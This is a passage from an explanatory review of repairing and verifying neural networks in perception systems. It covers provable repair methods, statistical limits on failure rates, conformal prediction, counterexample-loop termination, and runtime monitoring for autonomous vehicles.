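The experiment doesn't show whether SqueezeNet improved on difficult photographs in general. Sotoudeh and Thakur didn't measure this because, they say, the photographs have no common feature from which a repair could generalise. After repairing the network on 400 photographs, they could have tested it on the other 352.

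### From single images to whole regions

A region repair must make the answer right at every point of a continuous range. Suppose the margin in the example must be at least 0.1 for every *x* from 0 to 2. Both neurons are on throughout this range, so the margin follows a straight line and is lowest at one end. It is enough to require 2*p* + *r* ≥ 0.3 at *x* = 2 and *r* ≥ 0.3 at *x* = 0. The smallest solution is *r* = 0.3 and *p* = 0, which makes the margin exactly 0.1 across the range. The total change is twice as large as for the single point.

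A larger region usually contains several linear pieces, separated by the places where neurons switch, so the solver needs the corners of every piece. With two copies of the network, the repair can't move the boundaries between pieces, so correct answers at the corners of a piece guarantee correct answers throughout that piece.

Sotoudeh and Thakur used this to repair a small digit classifier for fog. Each region was the line of images between a clear digit and a foggy version of it, so it included every intermediate strength of fog. A hundred such lines had 16,024 corners. The repair raised accuracy on other foggy digits from 19.5% to 62.4% or 65.5%, depending on which layer was edited, and lowered accuracy on clear digits by 2.4 or 5.9 percentage points.

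With the better of two settings, fine-tuning on the same number of random points from the lines reached 79.5% accuracy on foggy digits and lost 3.2 points on clear ones. It took 1.6 seconds, while the two repairs took 11 minutes and 18 seconds. The repair gave a proof for the hundred lines, but fine-tuning improved accuracy more on new foggy images. However, fine-tuning was less dependable, because the other setting lost 31.4 points on clear digits.

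Sotoudeh and Thakur could compute the linear pieces efficiently only for one-dimensional regions, such as lines, and two-dimensional ones. The region of allowed changes around a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 dimensions and 2³⁰⁷² corners, even without counting the linear pieces inside it.

Even for an aircraft collision-avoidance network with only five inputs, the repair had to be limited to ten flat slices of the unsafe region. The repaired network got 5,176 of 5,466 other counterexamples right, and it made no errors on 5,466 inputs that the original network had handled correctly. The guarantee did not cover the 290 counterexamples that remained.

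### Keeping the ordinary structure

Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, use a single copy of the network. They add inequalities that force each neuron to stay on or off at the listed inputs, so the formula remains exact. The method can change the weights of one layer and the constants added in that layer and all later ones. It excludes any repair that switches a neuron on or off at those inputs, even if the switch would be harmless, so failing to find a repair doesn't prove that none exists.

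For a region, correct outputs at the corners are no longer enough, because the repaired network may bend between them. In one example from Tao and colleagues, the output had to stay between 0 and 0.4 for inputs from 1.5 to 3. Repairing the two ends gave outputs of 0.35 and 0.4, but the output was 0.532 at an input of 2, where a neuron switched on. They therefore first adjust the weights so that the network is linear over the whole region, and then repair the corners. This avoids counting the linear pieces, but a region of images still has too many corners to repair.

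*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that uses bounds like those of a verifier instead of corners. It bounds the features that reach the last layer for all inputs similar to a listed one, then finds the smallest change to that layer that works for every value within the bounds. Loose bounds could make the change larger than the real inputs require.

Region repair is hard in theory too. A verifier determines whether any bad input exists, whereas a repair tool must determine whether some choice of weights leaves no bad input. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) places a version with a limited number of weight changes in Σ₂ᵖ, a class of problems with this two-stage form, and conjectures that it is among the hardest in the class. It also notes that repair tools usually search over continuous weights and then round them.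 A repair that barely meets its requirement may no longer meet it after rounding.

### Vision transformers and the last layer

The last layer of a classifier is usually a weighted sum with no neurons after it that switch on or off, so a linear program can repair it. Nawas, Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, found that this works especially well for transformers. They also shrank the problem by changing only the weights for the categories of the images being repaired, which cut the solver's time for 700 images from 28,115 seconds to 261.

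In one test, they repaired a transformer called DeiT on 2,000 images, made by adding fog, frost, snow or brightness to just 20 photographs from four ImageNet categories. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, on clear photographs from all 1,000 categories and on new weather-altered images from those four.

| Method | Clear photographs | New weather-altered images | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
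| Linear program, last layer | +0.01 | +44.8 | 386 s |
| Fine-tuning, last layer | −0.28 | +54.3 | 2,282 s |
| One pass of fine-tuning, then linear program | +0.01 | +50.0 | 535 s |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | −81.5 | +36.2 | 2,681 s |

Fine-tuning all layers destroyed the network's accuracy, probably because it trained on only four categories. The other methods caused almost no loss of accuracy on clear photographs. But some of their gain on weather-altered images may have come from choosing the four categories more often, since every image in that test belonged to one of them. Testing on foggy photographs from the other 996 categories would have shown whether this happened, but Nawas and colleagues measured losses only on clear photographs.

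Whether the loss is small also depends on the type of network. The same linear program lowered the accuracy of ResNet-152, an older convolutional network, by 11.3 points on clear photographs. Nawas and colleagues leave the reason for the difference to future work.

One way to limit side effects is to require the repair to preserve chosen correct answers. *WARP* (2026), a repair method for text transformers, does this by adding inequalities for those answers alongside the ones that fix errors. An engineer could protect earlier fixes in the same way. However, this protects only the chosen examples, and the constraints become harder to satisfy as more examples are added.

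### Repair by search, without a proof

Many recent methods give up the guarantee to handle larger networks or vaguer faults. *DeepProv* (2025) reports raising a digit classifier's accuracy under PGD attack from 3.5% to 73.8%, while accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 97.7% to 97.0%. In *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for the neurons that contribute most to a fault, then search for better weights there. They report that accuracy typically falls by less than 2%.

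*RepTran* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) repaired specific confusions in a vision transformer by searching over 472 weights. On new images, the repairs fixed an average of 74.7% of the targeted errors, while searching over the same number of randomly chosen weights fixed only 8.3%. The repairs also broke 1.5% of the correct answers, which can still be a lot of images.

But the targeted errors are much rarer than the correct answers. For the most frequent confusion on CIFAR-100, the repair fixed about 20 of 21 errors in the test set and broke roughly 80 correct answers. In the worst case, on TinyImageNet, it fixed about 12 of 13 and broke around 490. These counts leave out any untargeted errors that the repair happened to correct. Ishimoto and colleagues call the trade-off reasonable. That may be true if the targeted error is far more dangerous than the others, but otherwise the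 repair could easily do more harm than good.

Ishimoto and colleagues also tried Nawas and colleagues' methods on the same larger block of weights near the end of the network. The linear program alone failed to finish within 30 minutes for five of the nine TinyImageNet faults. Adding a pass of fine-tuning before the linear program solved this. In relative terms, the combined method fixed 5% more of the targeted errors on new images than the search did and broke 20% fewer correct answers, but it took 51% longer.

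## What can be concluded when no failure is found

A repair can guarantee that a network gets every listed input right, but other failures may remain. Engineers usually run another search for them, and eventually a search finds none. The conclusions they can draw from that depend on how they chose the tests.

If engineers picked the tests by hand, or used a search that chose inputs based on earlier results, they know only that those inputs pass. The growing search times for squeezeDet's failures suggest that failures were becoming rarer, but don't show how rare. If engineers draw the tests at random from the conditions of use, they can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate, with a stated chance of being wrong. If a verifier proves that a set of inputs contains no counterexample, the failure rate on that set is zero, rounding errors aside.

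A proof is not always more useful than a statistical limit on the failure rate. The proof rules out every failure in the cases it covers, but those may be only tiny changes to a few thousand photographs. A statistical limit allows for some failures but can cover everything the system will encounter.

### A limit on the failure rate

Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of the scenes it will meet, and engineers test it on *n* scenes drawn independently. It passes each test with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it passes them all, they can reject any value of *p* that would have made this result very unlikely, say less than 5%. The largest value they can't reject satisfies

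(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the limit at 95% confidence is 0.03%, or one scene in about 3,300. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/*n*, or 0.046% for the same 10,000 tests.

Even a low failure rate per scene can mean frequent failures. A car that meets 5,000 scenes a day and fails on 0.03% of them fails three times every two days. To show that it fails on fewer than one scene in a million, engineers would need three million tests without a failure. *CUBICS* (2026), which describes a way to estimate the reliability of perception components, calls it infeasible to demonstrate safety by mileage alone.

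### Tests that break the conditions

The calculation assumes independent tests. Ten thousand video frames from 20 drives aren't independent, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If failures depend mainly on the road and weather of each drive, there are effectively only 20 tests, and the limit is about 14%.

The tests must also be drawn from the conditions in which the system will be used. Testing on random scenes from a renderer puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for scenes from that renderer, drawn with the probabilities its programmers chose. Real roads may differ both in how scenes look and in how often they occur.

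It isn't always clear how a study chose its tests. In their paper on VerifAI, Dreossi and colleagues tested a learned controller that balances a pole on a moving cart, and it failed 38 of 1,000 tests. According to the caption of their plot, the settings were random, which would put the failure rate between about 2.7% and 5.2% for that range of settings. According to the text, however, a reward function guided the sampling. In that case, 3.8% is the share of the search's tests that found a failure, and the controller's failure rate across that range could be quite different.

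Steering the tests affects the limit. For example, VerifAI learned a distribution for TaxiNet that placed about 95% of starting positions in one fifth of the runway. If a retrained TaxiNet passed 10,000 tests drawn from that distribution, only about 500 of them would have started in the other four fifths.

Importance weighting can partly correct for this. It weights each failure by the scene's probability in use divided by its probability in the search. If planes start equally often on every part of the runway, a failure in the heavily tested fifth has a weight of 0.2/0.95 = 0.21, and one elsewhere has a weight of 0.8/0.05 = 16. With ten failures in that fifth and one elsewhere, the raw failure rate is 0.11%, but the weighted estimate is (10 × 0.21 + 16)/10,000 = 0.18%. The weighted estimate is very uncertain because most of it comes from a single failure.

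If no test fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is the largest weight times 3/*n*, here 16 × 0.03% = 0.48%, because all the remaining failures could be in the scenes that the search was least likely to select. Weighting doesn't help if the search has no chance of selecting some scenes. A simple precaution is to draw one test in ten at random from the conditions of use and let the search choose the rest. If all 10,000 tests pass, the 1,000 random ones give a limit of 0.3%, and the other 9,000 had a better chance of finding a failure than random tests would have had.

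The network must also stay fixed. If an engineer retrains it on the failures in a test set and then runs the same tests again, it may score perfectly because it has memorised those failures.

Choosing among finished networks causes a milder version of the problem. Imagine 100 networks that each fail on 0.03% of scenes. Each has a 5% chance of passing 10,000 tests, so if they fail on different scenes, at least one will almost certainly pass. An engineer who picks that one and quotes 3/*n* as its limit will be wrong. Allowing for 100 candidates raises the limit to 7.6/*n*, or 0.076%, provided all of them were finished before the tests. When each round of training uses the results of the last, there is no such simple correction, and the engineer needs a fresh test set, which is much cheaper to render than to collect on a road.

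### Limits on the size of an error

A network that estimates position is always slightly wrong, so engineers often want a limit on its error, which conformal prediction supplies. Suppose they record the largest error in each of 99 test runs. If they rank the largest error from a new run with these, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of the original 99. The calculation needs no model of the camera or the network, but it requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the old and new runs is equally likely. Retraining the network or moving to a foggier place breaks that condition.

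Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, combine a statistical limit with a proof. They treat the network's estimate as the true state plus an error, set a statistical limit on that error, and calculate every state the vehicle could reach with errors within the limit. If none of those states is unsafe, the vehicle is safe with the same confidence that the error stays within the limit.

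Errors matter at every moment of a run. To have 95% confidence over 100 time steps by treating each separately, engineers need 99.95% at each step, which takes at least 1,999 runs. Geng and colleagues instead set different error limits for different regions of the vehicle's state, because a camera may, for instance, blur at high speed. They tested this on a standard problem in which a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, and on a one-tenth-scale racing car. In both tests, their method produced much smaller sets of reachable states than an earlier method that varied the limit over time.

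A limit that holds with 95% confidence overall can hold less often in some conditions. If a tenth of the runs are in fog, the limit could hold in only 60% of those and 98.9% of the others. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) found only one conformal method designed for bad driving conditions, and its published results combine all conditions.

Object detectors raise a further problem, because a missed pedestrian has no box whose error can be limited. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) extends conformal methods to detectors, with guarantees that hold for any number of calibration images. But according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, some methods cover only objects that the detector has already found. To cover missed objects, engineers can lower the detector's confidence threshold until it misses few enough on the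 calibration images, though this presumably produces more false boxes. They can also enlarge the boxes to cover the missed objects, but this fails on images where the detector drew no box. For one railway-signal task, two of three pretrained detectors could not reach the target by enlarging boxes.

None of this establishes whether a guarantee still holds in a new environment. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) add a separate probability that it does. They use recorded runs to estimate a range for each error rate, for example a 2% to 6% chance of placing the car one cell too far left. A program then finds the lowest probability of a safe run for any error rates within those ranges. They collect more runs in the new environment and calculate the probability that the true rates there lie within the same ranges.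 They might conclude that, with 90% probability, at least 97% of runs there are safe. The method still requires runs from the new environment, and the 90% depends partly on what they assumed about the error rates beforehand.

### When a counterexample loop has to end

A stronger guarantee would be that repeated correction eventually leaves no failures. Jha and Seshia study when this is true of counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). CEGIS must end if there are finitely many candidate programs and every counterexample rules out at least one.

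A loop between a learner and a checker may take a long time, though. Suppose that at most one of 100 brightness levels is faulty. To establish from examples alone that none is, the learner needs an example at all 100 levels. In learning theory, the teaching dimension is the smallest number of examples that is enough to identify any candidate, and Jha and Seshia give it as a lower limit on the counterexamples a loop needs. That limit ignores what the learner can conclude when the checker approves a proposal. A learner that starts by proposing "none is faulty" needs at most one counterexample if the checker can prove that proposal when it is true. If the checker can only search for counterexamples, finding none does not prove the proposal.

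With infinitely many candidate programs, the loop may never end, so Jha and Seshia consider whether the learner eventually settles on a correct program, even if nothing ever confirms that it is correct. In their setting, a program allows some whole numbers and rejects the others. The learner gradually receives every number that should be allowed, and the checker returns numbers that the current program wrongly allows.

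Suppose the correct rule either allows every number or allows numbers up to some cutoff. The learner first proposes to allow everything. If the checker objects, there must be a cutoff, so from then on the learner proposes the largest allowed number it has seen, which will eventually be right. But a checker that searches only up to 1,000 can't object if the cutoff is 5,000. The learner then has no reliable way to tell a distant cutoff from none. A checker that looks only below the largest allowed number seen so far fails in the same way, and engineers use something similar when they simulate a system for no longer than its longest known good run. (The paper's own examples omit the rule that allows everything, so a learner could solve them without any counterexamples, but the conclusion holds with the rule included.)

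Asking for the smallest counterexample instead of an arbitrary one doesn't let a learner find any more programs, because the learner can work out the smallest one itself by proposing programs that each allow a single number.

Ghosh describes how a learner that keeps only the latest counterexample can cycle through the same few forever. In rock-paper-scissors, such a learner answers rock with paper, then scissors with rock, then paper with scissors, and then the cycle repeats. If it kept all three counterexamples, it could determine that no single move beats them all. Jha and Seshia also find that a learner with limited memory can sometimes do better with the checker that looks only below earlier allowed numbers, because its answers provide information the learner has forgotten, but this advantage disappears when memory is unlimited.

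These theorems require the learner to fit every example so far. Retraining a network doesn't guarantee that, as squeezeDet's lost fixes showed, so the theorems don't apply to retrained networks. Because a computer stores each weight with finite precision, a network has a finite number of possible settings, but a million 32-bit weights allow 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ of them, so a guarantee that the loop ends after trying them all is of no practical use.

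Provable repair satisfies every example on its list, but the repaired network may still fail on others. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, prove that the loop of finding and repairing counterexamples ends for some simpler models and show that it can run forever in a more general setting. They leave the question open for neural networks, although common verifiers and search tools worked well for repair in their experiments.

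### No formula for a pedestrian

Nobody has a formula for "this picture contains a pedestrian", so proofs about vision networks cover only labelled photographs with tiny changes, or pictures that a chosen renderer can produce. Two photographs of the same cat almost always differ by more than 2 brightness levels at some pixel, so a proof that allows changes of up to 2 levels per pixel to one photograph seldom covers the other.

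Certified accuracy can still support a conclusion about new photographs, but only a statistical one. One of the CIFAR-10 networks in the verification competition had a certified accuracy of 66.04% on 10,000 test images. If those images are a random sample of the photographs the network will be used on, the same verifier should be able to certify about 66% of new ones, give or take a percentage point, leaving the other third without a proof.

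*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) recommends, as Ghosh does, writing the requirement for the whole vehicle, for example "keep a minimum distance from every object while moving". Boeing's 1.5-metre rule for TaxiNet is one such requirement.

Checking a distance rule works well in a simulator, where the position of every object is known. On a road, the car has only its sensors, and if its camera network misses a pedestrian, a distance check based on the same network will miss the pedestrian too. Seshia and colleagues recognise that the vehicle also needs sensors that can check such a requirement. A distance rule is also incomplete, since a car that never moves satisfies it.

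### Environment models and monitoring

A proof about a whole vehicle also requires a model of its surroundings. If the model lets other drivers do anything, the verifier will report many crashes that no car could avoid, making the useful counterexamples hard to find. If it allows too few behaviours, the proof will omit real dangers. Seshia and colleagues recommend learning parts of the model from data, such as people's behaviour in driving simulators, and carrying any uncertainty in the model through to the result.

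They also propose looking for assumptions that guarantee the requirement and that the vehicle can check as it runs. For a taxiing aircraft, these might be that the centreline is visible and that the position estimate is accurate to within half a metre. A monitor could plausibly use the camera to check that the centreline is visible, but checking the position estimate requires another source of position, such as satellite navigation. If that source were always accurate enough, the aircraft might not need the camera network.

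In an arrangement called Simplex, a simpler, verified controller can take over when an assumption fails. Seshia and colleagues consider such a backup necessary for self-driving cars because they expect proofs at the design stage to be difficult, if not impossible.

Ten years later, writing the requirements is still a bottleneck, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). It proposes that large AI models draft requirements and test scenarios, which people and automatic consistency checks would then review. After release, *CUBICS* updates the confidence in a perception component for each situation as data from actual use arrive.

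Guarantees for monitored systems tend to weaken the longer the system runs. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) describes a shield, a program that restricts a system to actions calculated to be safe given the system's uncertain perception. If the shield picks an acceptable action with probability at least β, and such an action keeps the system safe with probability at least γ, the system stays safe for *H* steps with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ. With βγ = 0.999, this bound is 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000, which take less than two minutes at ten steps a second. The true probability may be much higher, because the bound assumes the worst case at every step. The guarantee also requires that the perception errors were estimated correctly from recorded data, which is itself true only with a stated probability.
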